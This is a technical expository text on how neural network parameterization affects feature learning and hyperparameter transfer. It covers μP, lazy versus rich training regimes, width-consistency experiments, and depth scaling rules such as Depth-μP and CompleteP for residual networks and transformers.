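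A learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$ would make the features move by a constant amount, but the output would then grow as $\sqrt n$. At the start, the $n$ products of features and output weights have random signs and mostly cancel. A training step pushes the features along the direction of the output weights, so the new contributions share a sign and add up. Starting the output weights at $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ keeps this sum the same size as $n$ grows. The starting output is then close to zero, and Yang and Hu prove that any feature-learning limit of this kind must start at exactly zero.

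With this change alone, the first layer's features would move by only about $1/n$, so μP also enlarges the steps of the input weights. Yang and Hu checked the predicted learning rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The largest usable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under the standard parameterization and stayed constant under μP.

### Kernel or features, but not both

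Yang and Hu call a parameterization *stable* if, as width grows, the hidden activity starts at a constant size and neither the activity nor the output blows up during training. A stable parameterization is *trivial* if the output of the infinitely wide network never changes. The other stable parameterizations differ in one exponent $r$, chosen so that the last hidden layer's features change by about $n^{-r}$:

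$$r = \min(a_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}},\; 2a_{\text{out}} + c) + c - 1 + \min_{l}\left(2a_l + [l = 1]\right).$$

The last minimum runs over every layer except the output, and $[l=1]$ is 1 for the input layer and 0 otherwise. The first minimum gives the size of the gradient that reaches the hidden layers. The terms $c$ and $2a_l$ come from the step size. The $-1$ appears because a weight update acts on $n$ incoming activations at once. For the input layer, $[l=1]$ cancels the $-1$ because the number of input coordinates is fixed. The formula gives $\tfrac12 + 1 - 1 + 0 = \tfrac12$ for the standard parameterization with $c=1$, and $1 + 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for μP.

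A parameterization is stable exactly when it meets these conditions:

- The starting activity has the right size: $a_1 + b_1 = 0$, $a_l + b_l = 1/2$ for the hidden weights, and $a_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}} \ge 1/2$.
- The features do not blow up: $r \ge 0$.
- The output does not blow up: $2a_{\text{out}} + c \ge 1$ and $a_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}} + r \ge 1$.

A parameterization is non-trivial when at least one of the two output conditions holds with equality. Yang and Hu prove that a stable, non-trivial parameterization learns features when $r = 0$ and reduces to a kernel method when $r > 0$, so it always does exactly one of the two.

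If $r > 0$, each unit's input moves so little that its nonlinearity is effectively linear. The output then changes in proportion to the step size, as in a kernel method. If $r = 0$, the input already moves substantially, and doubling the learning rate doubles that movement. A nonlinearity such as tanh levels off for large inputs, so its response cannot double, and training can't be that of a fixed kernel.

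A parameterization with $r = 0$ can still leave some layers untrained. For example, dividing a standard network's output by $\sqrt n$ and using a constant learning rate gives $r = 0$ but freezes the input layer in the limit. In μP, each layer's own weight updates change the next layer's activity by an amount of constant order in $n$, and the initial output weights and their updates both contribute to changes in the output. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable parameterization in their class with these properties, up to the shift by $\theta$.

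The theorem is proved for tanh and a smooth version of ReLU. It fails for a linear network in which training adjusts only the first layer, since that network learns features and is also a kernel method. The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps as width goes to infinity, whereas earlier work on a toy model found that a large learning rate could push a network out of the kernel regime if the number of steps grew with the logarithm of the width. Standard networks of ordinary width do learn features, because $1/\sqrt n$ is not zero at finite width.

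Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, reaches the same conclusion by counting free choices. A three-layer linear network has nine quantities to set: three multipliers, three starting scales and three sizes of feature change. Three requirements fix six of them: the output must change by a constant amount, every layer's change must help reduce the loss, and no layer may be effectively frozen. Setting the starting activity of the two hidden layers fixes two more. This leaves one choice, which Karkada calls the richness of training. At finite width, behaviour shifts smoothly from lazy to feature learning as richness grows, and the sharp break in Yang and Hu's theorem appears only at infinite width. For example, a parameterization with $r = 1/4$ counts as a kernel method, although at width 10,000 its features would still change by about 10%.

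### The first experiments

Yang and Hu tested the theory on two tasks that depend on learned representations. The first was *word2vec*, an early method for representing words as vectors, in which a network learns to predict a word from its neighbours. They measured how often the vectors solved analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?" The training texts were text8, the first 100 million characters of a cleaned copy of Wikipedia from 2006, and fil9, a longer extract from the same copy.

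| Analogy accuracy (%) | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, μP | Infinite width, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The zeros are expected in theory because the NTK limit leaves the word vectors random, so its answer is a uniform guess among the 71,291 words of text8 or the 142,276 words of fil9. The finite networks used μP, and their accuracy rose with width towards that of the infinite-width μP limit. The limit was less than one percentage point more accurate than the 1,024-unit network on both texts.

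The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A network had to tell five unfamiliar characters apart after seeing one example of each. It first trained on many such tasks, using a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. The NTK limit of a linear network with one hidden layer scored 41.68%, against 20% for guessing. A finite version of the same network with only eight hidden units, which could learn features, scored 64.54%. The μP limit of the linear network also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features helped more than having a nonlinearity.

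These 2020 experiments provide limited evidence about large networks. Yang and Hu used linear networks with one hidden layer because the computation needed to find the μP limit exactly can grow exponentially with the number of training steps in nonlinear networks. They also chose tasks on which random features were bound to do badly, whereas Geiger and colleagues found fully connected networks that did better in the lazy regime. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* later avoided the exponential growth by using a modified form of gradient descent. Its infinite-width networks outperformed normally trained finite ones on CIFAR-10 and Omniglot.

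### The same rule in terms of matrix norms

The proofs behind μP track the distribution of every layer's activity through training, and many practitioners found them hard to follow. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived the same rule from elementary linear algebra. The *spectral norm* of a matrix, $\|A\|_*$, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If layer $l$ has $n_l$ units, their condition is that every weight matrix and every update to it should satisfy

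$$\|W_l\|_* \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}}, \qquad \|\Delta W_l\|_* \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}},$$

where $\sim$ means "up to a factor that does not depend on width".

The square roots come from the lengths of the feature vectors. A vector of $n$ entries that each have a size of about 1 has length about $\sqrt n$, so a layer has to turn a vector of length $\sqrt{n_{l-1}}$ into one of length $\sqrt{n_l}$. If the features are $h_l = W_l h_{l-1}$, one training step changes them by

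$$\Delta h_l = \Delta W_l\, h_{l-1} + W_l\, \Delta h_{l-1} + \Delta W_l\, \Delta h_{l-1}.$$

The spectral condition stops any of these terms from growing larger than order $\sqrt{n_l}$. The form of the gradient descent update also keeps the change from being much smaller. A matrix can have a large spectral norm and still have little effect on a particular vector, but for a single example the update is the product of an error signal and the incoming activity, $\Delta W_l = -\eta_l\, g_l h_{l-1}^\top$, where $\eta_l$ is the layer's learning rate. Applying this matrix to $h_{l-1}$ multiplies the vector's length by exactly the matrix's spectral norm. The features therefore change by order $\sqrt{n_l}$ unless the three terms happen to cancel.

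This also explains how features can change a lot when individual weights hardly change. Consider a square hidden matrix of width 10,000 under μP, whose entries start at about 0.01. One step changes each entry by about 0.0001, or 1%. The *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is about 100 for the starting weights and about 1 for the update. But the starting matrix spreads its strength over 10,000 directions, so its spectral norm is only about 2. The update concentrates all its strength on the direction of the incoming activity, so its spectral norm is also about 1, and it changes the features by an amount that doesn't depend on width. Under the standard parameterization with its learning rate of $1/n$, the update's spectral norm would be about 0.01.

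Yang and colleagues show that this is the only scaling of spectral norms equivalent to μP. They use "feature learning" to mean that features change by the right amount, and acknowledge that other researchers use the term to mean learning interpretable features. A change of this size is necessary for interpretable features to develop, but it doesn't guarantee them.

The spectral condition makes it easier to adapt μP to new optimizers. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive rules for AdamW, ADOPT, LAMB, Sophia, Shampoo and Muon, which are all methods for training language models. For example, AdamW, a variant of Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every entry of the update is roughly plus or minus the learning rate. For a single training example, an $n$ by $n$ matrix of such signs has a spectral norm of $n$, so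 the learning rate for hidden weights must fall as $1/n$. Under plain gradient descent, μP keeps that learning rate constant. ADOPT and Sophia follow the AdamW rule. A recent version of Muon rescales each update to meet the condition, so its learning rate needs no adjustment for width.

The result for LAMB is less certain. LAMB rescales each layer's update so that its Frobenius norm matches that of the weights, and the derivation treats the weights' Frobenius norm as roughly equal to their spectral norm. For a random $n \times n$ matrix, the Frobenius norm is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt n/2$. This gap, combined with the paper's assumption that updates have low rank, suggests that the learning rate for hidden weights should fall as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of staying constant. But in the paper's runs, the same learning rate worked best across the widths tested. Real updates may have higher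 rank than the derivation assumes, or the widths may be too close together to show the difference.

All these derivations analyse one step of a linear network on a single example and assume that the batch size stays fixed as width grows. Gupta and colleagues call this assumption a limitation because the best batch size usually increases with model size. Their tests on small language models supported the rules for learning rates.

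### What μP leaves open

μP fixes how the size of feature changes depends on width, but not the size itself. In the two-layer example, multiply the output by a constant $\alpha$ and divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, so that the network is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i v_i u_i x, \qquad \text{with learning rate } \frac{n}{2\alpha^2}.$$

As in the argument of Chizat and colleagues, each feature now needs to change by only about $1/\alpha$ of its starting size. With $\alpha = 10$, features change by 10% at every width, so even a network with a million units is as lazy as an NTK network of width 100. Setting $\alpha = \sqrt n$ gives the NTK parameterization, which is why an NTK network becomes lazier as it widens. μP holds $\alpha$ constant, but its value must still be chosen. Yeom and colleagues showed experimentally that the best value depends on the task and the amount of data.

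Under the standard or NTK parameterization, extra width weakens feature learning, so a difference in implicit bias between small and large networks may come from lazy training. Under μP with a fixed $\alpha$, extra width does not have this effect. Yang and Hu also prove that a feature-learning network becomes deterministic in the infinite-width limit, so every random initialization leads to the same function when the sequence of training examples is the same. The theory therefore predicts that, for fixed data, depth and number of training steps, widening a μP network eventually stops changing its implicit bias.

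μP gives no general rule for which features a network learns. In the earlier example, red squares are labelled A and blue circles B, with colour written as $\pm 2$ and shape as $\pm 1$. When an infinitely wide two-layer linear network is trained on these examples under μP, every update to its function points along $(2, 1)$, so it ends at the coefficients $(0.4, 0.2)$, the same solution that lazy training reaches. Its hidden layer changes to respond most strongly to a blend of colour and shape in which colour counts double, but the network still assigns the red circle to A. In a nonlinear network with more varied examples, the two regimes can reach different solutions, but μP does not by itself favour shape over colour.

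## Image and language models trained at many widths

The theory behind μP predicts that widening a network eventually stops changing the function it learns, but not the width at which this happens. If that width were billions of units, the prediction would be irrelevant to the networks people use. To measure it, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained the same architectures at many widths under μP and compared what the networks learned.

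They used three main datasets. CIFAR-5m contains five million small pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and the second dataset was a subset of about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. On both, they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with residual connections. They also trained a four-layer transformer to guess hidden words in Wikipedia articles from the third dataset, Wikitext-103. Width here means the number of channels in each layer of the image network, or the length of the vector that represents each word in the transformer.

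The main experiments used *online* training, in which a network sees each example only once. On ImageNet the networks made several passes over the data, but heavy random changes to the pictures made them look different each time. Training this way gives a network little chance to memorize examples and resembles how developers train large language models.

Two networks with equal losses can still have learned different functions. For example, two classifiers that each mislabel 10% of pictures may mislabel different ones. Vyas and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' outputs on single test inputs, their feature kernels, and the transformer's attention matrices, which record how much each word position draws on every other. They used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for infinite width.

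| Dataset | Network | Training | Width at which the loss curves settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet-18 | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | four passes, altered pictures | near 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

These are widths that people use in practice. The language model GPT-3, for example, has a width of up to 12,288.

The other comparisons agreed with the loss curves. Sufficiently wide networks all gave the correct class of a fixed test picture nearly the same score throughout training, and over the whole test set, scores got steadily closer to the widest network's as width grew. Before training, the inputs to the units in the last block of the image network followed a bell curve. Training changed this distribution to a shape that was almost the same at every width. Feature kernels and attention matrices also converged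 as width grew. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the jagged rises and falls in the loss lined up across widths.

This consistency depended on μP. In a separate test, Vyas and colleagues set up a small convolutional network so that its μP and NTK versions were identical at width 128. As they widened the NTK version, it trained more slowly and its kernel matched the labels less well.

### Why the agreement broke down

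On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the narrower networks eventually fell behind the common loss curve, the narrowest first. A finite width $n$ changes the average NTK by roughly $1/n$, and the errors depend exponentially on the kernel, so a small difference grows during training. Suppose an error shrinks as $e^{-t}$ at infinite width and as $e^{-0.99t}$ at width 1,000. The narrower network's error is 10% larger at $t = 10$ but 2.7 times as large at $t = 100$. At width 2,000 the rate would be about 0.995, and the gap would not reach 10% until $t = 20$.

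This simple picture does not hold late in training. Vyas and colleagues found that the final loss at width $n$ on the two harder datasets closely followed $Cn^{-\beta} + D$. The theory of small corrections predicts $\beta = 1$ for every task, but the fitted exponents varied between tasks and were far from 1. The good fit still suggests that the losses approach a limit as width grows.

Networks of different widths differed more when they trained repeatedly on the same data. When the image networks made many passes over 200,000 pictures from CIFAR-5m, their training losses fell close to zero and differed between widths even for the widest networks, although their losses on new pictures converged across widths. With 50,000 pictures, half of them wrongly labeled, losses on new pictures also differed between widths, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. *Deep Linear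 Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds a similar contrast in a solvable model, where the loss improves steadily with width on fresh data but can show overfitting peaks on repeated data.

### Variance and the bias of narrow width

A narrow network can do worse than a wide one because its random starting weights matter more, or because narrow networks tend towards a worse function. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different starting weights separates the two effects. Suppose the right output is 1, a very wide network gives 0.95, and two narrow networks give 0.5 and 0.9. The narrow networks' average squared error is 0.13, and their averaged output, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The wide network's squared error is 0.0025. Averaging reduces the narrow networks' error by 0.04, which is the *variance*. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap of 0.0875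 between the narrow and wide networks the *bias of narrow width*.

At large widths, the bias and variance were both small. At narrow widths, the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network beat an average of many narrow ones. The gap was larger on the harder tasks. Geiger and colleagues had found that averaging medium-sized networks gave about the same gain as widening them, so this result suggests that their conclusion doesn't extend to harder datasets.

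Vyas and colleagues explain the bias through the eigenvectors of the NTK, the patterns that a lazy network learns at different speeds. If $c_k$ is the amount of the target that lies along pattern $k$, the loss at time $t$ is

$$L(t) = \sum_k c_k^2\, e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

Width could change the speeds $\lambda_k$ or the amounts $c_k$. In small lazy networks that learned a quadratic function, the speeds were almost the same at every width, but narrow networks had more of the target along slow patterns. For example, if one pattern has $\lambda = 1$ and another has $\lambda = 0.1$, a wide network with 10% of the target's squared size along the slow pattern has a loss of about 0.06 at $t = 3$, while a narrow network with 20% has a loss of about 0.11.

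The kernels of the trained image networks showed the same effect. This second test is indirect, because it predicts how a kernel method would learn with the network's final kernel, but the real kernel changed during training. Stronger feature learning also reduced the effect in the small networks. Still, the account explains why averaging doesn't help, since every narrow network is slow on the same parts of the task. On this account, a narrow network learns part of the task more slowly than a wide one, rather than tending toward a different kind of solution.

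### Tuning a small network to train a large one

μP became popular for a more practical reason. Finding a good learning rate means training a network many times, which is unaffordable for the largest models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, proposed tuning a small network and copying its settings to a large one, which they called μTransfer. This is *hyperparameter transfer*. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its width went from 256 to 8,192. Under μP it stayed put.

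Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter network of width 256 were then used to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison with the rerun is imperfect because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the new model trained at higher numerical precision. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably, since their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model.

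The best settings can transfer from a small network to a large one even though the two learn different functions. If they learned the same function, there would be no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the best settings must therefore converge at a smaller width than the function does, and in 2022 nobody could explain why.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when tuning a small network and reusing its settings on a large one saves compute. Near the best learning rate the loss is roughly quadratic, so an error of size $b$ in the learning rate raises the loss by about $b^2$. If the loss at width $n$ approaches its infinite-width value as $n^{-\alpha}$ and the best learning rate approaches its own limit as $n^{-\beta}$, tuning the small network beats tuning the large one directly exactly when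 $\beta > \alpha/2$. μP alone doesn't guarantee this. When a two-layer network learned a target that depended on only a few directions of its input, the best learning rate jumped at width 8,192, so a rate tuned on a narrower network would have been a poor choice at that width.

To explain why transfer usually works, Ghosh and colleagues split each update of a language model into its few most effective directions and the rest. The effective directions produced most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width, so they largely determine the best learning rate. The contribution of the other directions grew with width, especially late in training. The effective directions mostly improved predictions on easy examples, while the others mostly improved them on hard ones. The pattern was clear with Adam and weaker with Muon. This fits the results of Vyas and colleagues,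 since networks of different widths would agree early in training and on easy tasks, and differ later on hard ones.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate for linear networks converges to a constant as width grows. For transformers, it's less clear that μP works for the reasons its theory gives. The theory assumes few training steps relative to width, a fixed dataset, and updates that line up fully with the activity they act on. None of these assumptions holds in ordinary language-model training.

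Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which parts of μP matter. With the AdamW optimizer, μP differs from the standard parameterization of a transformer in four ways, and they trained transformers with all 16 combinations of these changes. Almost all of μP's advantage came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, the table that converts each word into a vector. The $1/n$ learning rate that hidden layers need is too low for the embedding layer, which looks up an entry instead of adding up $n$ inputs. Raising only this rate in the standard network made training smooth and let hyperparameters transfer nearly as well as under μP. Lowering it in a μP network made training unstable.

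Transfer can also fail outright. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied nGPT, a transformer that rescales its weights and activity to a fixed length. Its best learning rate changed with width, and its updates lined up only partly with the activity. Replacing the usual $1/n$ rule for the hidden layers with $n^{-3/4}$, along with other changes, restored transfer across width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites further evidence that transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

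### More units as more chances

Width can also help a network find a feature at all. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies *sparse parity*, a task in which $k$ of $n$ switches control a light and flipping any one of the $k$ toggles it. The network sees random settings of all the switches and has to find the $k$ that control the light. The settings of fewer than $k$ of these switches give no information about the light, so the data look like noise until the network has found all $k$.

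With 300 switches and $k = 4$, there are about 331 million possible sets. A few dozen examples would in principle identify the right one, but gradient descent cannot simply check every set. Edelman and colleagues prove that if its gradients contain small worst-case errors, it needs roughly

$$\text{parameters} \times \text{training steps} \times \text{examples} \;\gtrsim\; \delta\binom{n}{k}$$

to succeed with probability $\delta$, up to constants and logarithms. The bound lets a larger network make up for fewer examples. A lazy network can't make this trade, because any fixed kernel needs on the order of $n^k$ examples however wide the network is.

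The trade between width and data is easiest to see when each hidden unit starts connected to only $s$ of the $n$ inputs, chosen at random. The chance that these include all $k$ relevant inputs is about $(s/n)^k$, and a unit connected to all $k$ needs on the order of $s^{k-1}$ examples to identify them, instead of $n^{k-1}$. With $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, lowering $s$ from 50 to 10 cuts the chance from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 10,000, but also cuts the number of examples such a unit needs by a factor of 125. At $s = 10$, a network with tens of thousands of units, unlike one with 100, will probably contain a few such units.

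Edelman and colleagues checked this with about 200,000 training runs on two-layer networks. Widths ranged from 10 to 100,000, datasets from 100 to a million examples, and $n$ from 50 to 300, with $k$ equal to 3 or 4. They ran each combination 50 times and counted a run as a success if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less. Wider networks succeeded more often in every setting, apart from differences small enough to be chance, and they succeeded with far fewer than $n^k$ examples. This also held when the units started connected to all the inputs. At some widths, the success rate fell and then rose again as the dataset grew.

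A smaller experiment supports the explanation. After training a network with 100 units, the researchers kept only the five units with the largest weights and reset those weights to their starting values. These five units learned the task quickly when retrained, but most sets of five units with new random weights did not. However, the main runs used the same learning rate at every width and PyTorch's default initialization instead of μP, so they do not fully separate the effect of the number of units from the effect of the changes in scale that come with it.

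Width also helped on 16 real datasets of tables, such as credit records, though less dramatically. Wider networks generally had lower error, particularly on small samples. The best networks beat the best random forests, a standard method for tables, on 7 of the 16 datasets when trained on all the data, but on only 2 when trained on 1% of it.

### Refining a solution or changing it

If networks above a certain width learn nearly the same features, widening them further should refine the solution they learn more than it changes the type of solution. A μP network that classifies red circles by colour at a width of 1,000 should still do so at 10,000, if its behaviour has already settled at 1,000. The extra width would mainly lower the error on hard examples.

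Sparse parity shows why the proviso matters. With few examples, a narrow network can fit the labels by memorizing them, while a wider one finds the switches and learns the general rule. Extra units stop helping once the network almost always contains a lucky unit, but the width at which this happens grows steeply with $k$. By analogy, a feature that depends on many properties at once might appear only in very wide networks, even though simpler features settled at much smaller widths.

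Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed amount of training. Developers usually train wider models for longer and on more data, and longer training raises the width needed for models of different widths to agree. The study's language experiments also used fairly small models, and nobody knows at what width models trained on trillions of words would agree.

None of these experiments used ambiguous training data or measured how abstract the features were. The test inputs resembled the training inputs, and two networks can agree on all such inputs while disagreeing about an unfamiliar one, such as a red circle. The matching feature kernels make a large disagreement less likely, but they were also computed on ordinary inputs.

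## Residual networks made deeper: two ways to scale the layers

μP covers changes in width at a fixed depth. Extra layers raise a separate problem in networks with residual connections, because every block of layers adds its own correction to the same running sum, the *residual stream*. In a network with $L$ blocks, the stream $h$ changes at block $\ell$ by

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-a} F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

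where $F_\ell$ is the block's output and the exponent $a$ determines how much to shrink it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, proposed $a = 1/2$, a rule they call *Depth-μP*. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argued for $a = 1$ and called their rule *CompleteP*. Both rules keep μP for width.

### Random and learned contributions

Suppose a network has 64 blocks, and each block's output starts as an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, which grows with depth. Multiplying each output by $64^{-1/2} = 1/8$ ($a = 1/2$) reduces this to 1, while multiplying by $1/64$ ($a = 1$) reduces it to $1/8$. With 6,400 blocks, the two standard deviations would be 1 and $1/80$. As depth grows, the random part of the stream therefore stays the same size at $a = 1/2$ and shrinks toward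 zero at $a = 1$.

Learned changes mostly share a sign, as they do across the units of a wide layer, because a training step moves every block to reduce the same error. Sixty-four changes of size $s$ then add up to about $64s$, whereas changes with random signs would add up to about $8s$. To change the stream by a constant amount, each block should change its contribution by about $1/64$. At $a = 1/2$ the multiplier is $1/8$, so the weights need to change by about $1/8$. At $a = 1$ the multiplier is $1/64$, so they need to change by about 1.

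| With 64 blocks | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random contribution of one block | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Sum of the random contributions | 1 | 1/8 |
| Change in each block's weights | 1/8 | 1 |
| Learned change in one block's contribution | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Sum of the learned changes | 1 | 1 |

In general, the weights should change by about $L^{a-1}$. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so its learning rate should fall as $1/\sqrt L$ under Depth-μP and stay constant under CompleteP. With plain gradient descent, the gradient already contains the multiplier, so the learning rate should stay constant under Depth-μP but not under CompleteP.

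The choice $a = 1/2$ would be too large if training made the blocks too alike. In a 64-block network where every block multiplied its input by the same weight of 1, the stream would grow by a factor of $(1 + 1/8)^{64}$, or about 1,900, compared with 2.7 for a multiplier of $1/64$. Yang and colleagues argue that random starting weights and small updates keep the blocks from ever becoming this similar.

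### Feature diversity

Yang and colleagues classified the possible combinations of multiplier and update size for blocks that contain a single weight matrix. With $a$ below $1/2$, the residual stream blows up before training starts. With $a$ above 1, the weight updates would have to grow with depth, and the activity explodes during training. The size of each block's learned change also matters. If it is larger than about $1/L$, training becomes unstable, and if it is smaller, the network stops learning as depth grows. Every value of $a$ from $1/2$ to 1, combined with a learned change of about $1/L$ per block, avoids these failures and lets the stream change by an amount that doesn't depend on depth.

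They chose $1/2$ from this range because it also preserves *feature diversity*, the random differences between what successive layers contribute. In a network with 10,000 blocks, for example, 100 neighbouring blocks make up 1% of the depth. At $a = 1/2$, the random contributions of these blocks move the stream by about 0.1 and the learned changes move it by about 0.01, so neighbouring layers differ mainly through randomness. At $a = 1$, the random contributions move it by only 0.001, so the stream follows a smooth path and neighbouring layers do almost the same thing. At infinite depth, the stream traces a continuous random walk when $a = 1/2$ and a smooth curve when $a = 1$.

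Feature diversity in this sense measures variation between layers, not the number of different concepts a network represents. More of it seemed to help in practice. Among a family of nonlinearities that includes ReLU, the absolute value gives the most feature diversity, and it performed significantly better in the experiments. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with thousands of single-matrix blocks using settings tuned on shallower networks.

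### Why transformer blocks break the square-root rule

A transformer's blocks contain several weight matrices each. The simplest case is a block that multiplies its input by two numbers, $F = w_2 w_1 h$. Let both weights start at 1 and change by $\delta = L^{a-1}$. The product becomes

$$(1+\delta)^2 = 1 + 2\delta + \delta^2 .$$

A block that responded linearly to its weights would contribute $2\delta$. The $\delta^2$ term appears only because the two weights change together. At $a = 1/2$ with 64 blocks, $\delta$ is $1/8$ and the second term is $1/16$ of the first. With 6,400 blocks, that ratio falls to $1/160$. At $a = 1$, $\delta$ is 1 at every depth, so the second term is always half of the first.

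Very deep networks with $a = 1/2$ are therefore lazy inside each block, even though their residual stream changes by a constant amount. Each of the thousands of blocks contributes only a small part of that change, so its weights don't have to move far. Chizat and colleagues found the same effect with large output scales. Dey and colleagues call training *complete feature learning* when no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights below it, and show that only $a = 1$ allows this at unlimited depth. In their toy network, the nonlinear part of a block's update shrank as $1/\sqrt L$ at $a = 1/2$, as the calculation predicts. A block with a single matrix avoids the problem because its output is linear in its weights.

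Yang and colleagues had found the same weakness. They showed that in blocks with two or more layers, keeping features diverse forces the changes in different matrices to add instead of multiplying. Networks with these blocks performed worse, and their best settings changed with depth, both in simple residual networks and in a transformer trained on web text. They concluded that no exponent would make settings transfer properly across depth for these blocks.

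Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, reached the $1/L$ rule by a shorter route. Let $m$ be the multiplier of a block with two matrices, and let $\|W\|$ be the spectral norm, adjusted for the widths of the layers. They require each kind of update to contribute about $1/L$ to the stream:

$$m\|\Delta W_2\|\|W_1\| \sim m\|W_2\|\|\Delta W_1\| \sim m\|\Delta W_2\|\|\Delta W_1\| \sim \frac1L .$$

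Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third gives $m\|W_2\|\|W_1\| \sim 1/L$, so the block's starting strength must be $1/L$, not $1/\sqrt L$. The same rule holds for longer blocks. A block with a single matrix has no third condition, so any starting strength up to $1/\sqrt L$ is allowed. This derivation uses a linear network and one training step, and it assumes that updates to two matrices at once should matter. Someone who cared more about feature diversity could reject that assumption.

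### Tests on transformers

Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for the best learning rate and starting scale at each depth. With $a = 1$ both stayed put. They shifted at $a = 1/2$, and also under μP and the standard parameterization, which do not shrink the blocks at all. The researchers then trained larger models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common budget for using compute efficiently. The learning rate mattered less here, but $a = 1$ still gave the lowest loss. These are the losses on new text for models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to and from vectors:

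| Rule | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth multiplier | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| $a = 1/2$ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| $a = 1$ | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP saves an estimated 11.8% of the compute μP would need to match these results for the 32-layer shape, and 34.4% for the 179-layer one. The square-root rule did worse than no depth multiplier. CompleteP also made narrow, deep models more competitive. With CompleteP, a model whose width was only 12 times its depth came within 1% of the best loss, while under μP the ratio had to be at least 39. The compute estimates come from a curve fitted to three model sizes. The theory, like that for width, assumes a fixed amount of training.

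Later experiments also favour $1/L$ for transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that in GPT-2-style language models it gave stable feature learning and let settings transfer across width and depth, while the standard parameterization and the square-root rule often failed. In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) extended the rule to Scion, an optimizer that limits a matrix norm of each layer's update. This required new proofs because Scion's updates have a different structure from Adam's. The learning rate transferred across depth in a language model, an image transformer and an image network without attention. Their analysis also gives a stable learning rate at $a = 1/2$, but they present $a = 1$ as the exponent that keeps the layers out of the lazy regime.

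The square-root rule still has some support. Shigida and colleagues, who used $1/L$ for their own normalized transformer, reviewed the literature and concluded that transfer at $a = 1$ "appears uncontested" but transfer at other exponents is "not a settled issue". They cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who observed transfer at both exponents, and a concurrent study by Ren and colleagues of a different normalized model that needed the square-root rule.

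Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, propose a rule that looks different. The learning rate falls as depth to the power $-3/2$, so doubling the depth divides it by about 2.8. They scale each block's starting weights by $1/\sqrt{L}$ and use no multiplier. A multiplier would weaken both a block's starting output and every later update, but smaller starting weights weaken only the starting output, so the learning rate must be lowered to shrink the updates. Their experiments on convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers supported the exponent. However, the rule controls the size of the first update, which does not establish whether the blocks become lazy.

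### Keeping both properties by changing the shape

*Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) traces the conflict between feature learning and feature diversity to the usual shape of a transformer. Each feed-forward block reads a residual stream of width $N$, passes it through $M$ hidden units and writes the result back, so a network with $L$ layers has $K = ML$ hidden units. When every hidden unit learns at full strength, the random variation that the blocks add to the stream is proportional to $N/K$. Transformers commonly use $M = 4N$, which makes this ratio $1/(4L)$, so it shrinks as layers are added.

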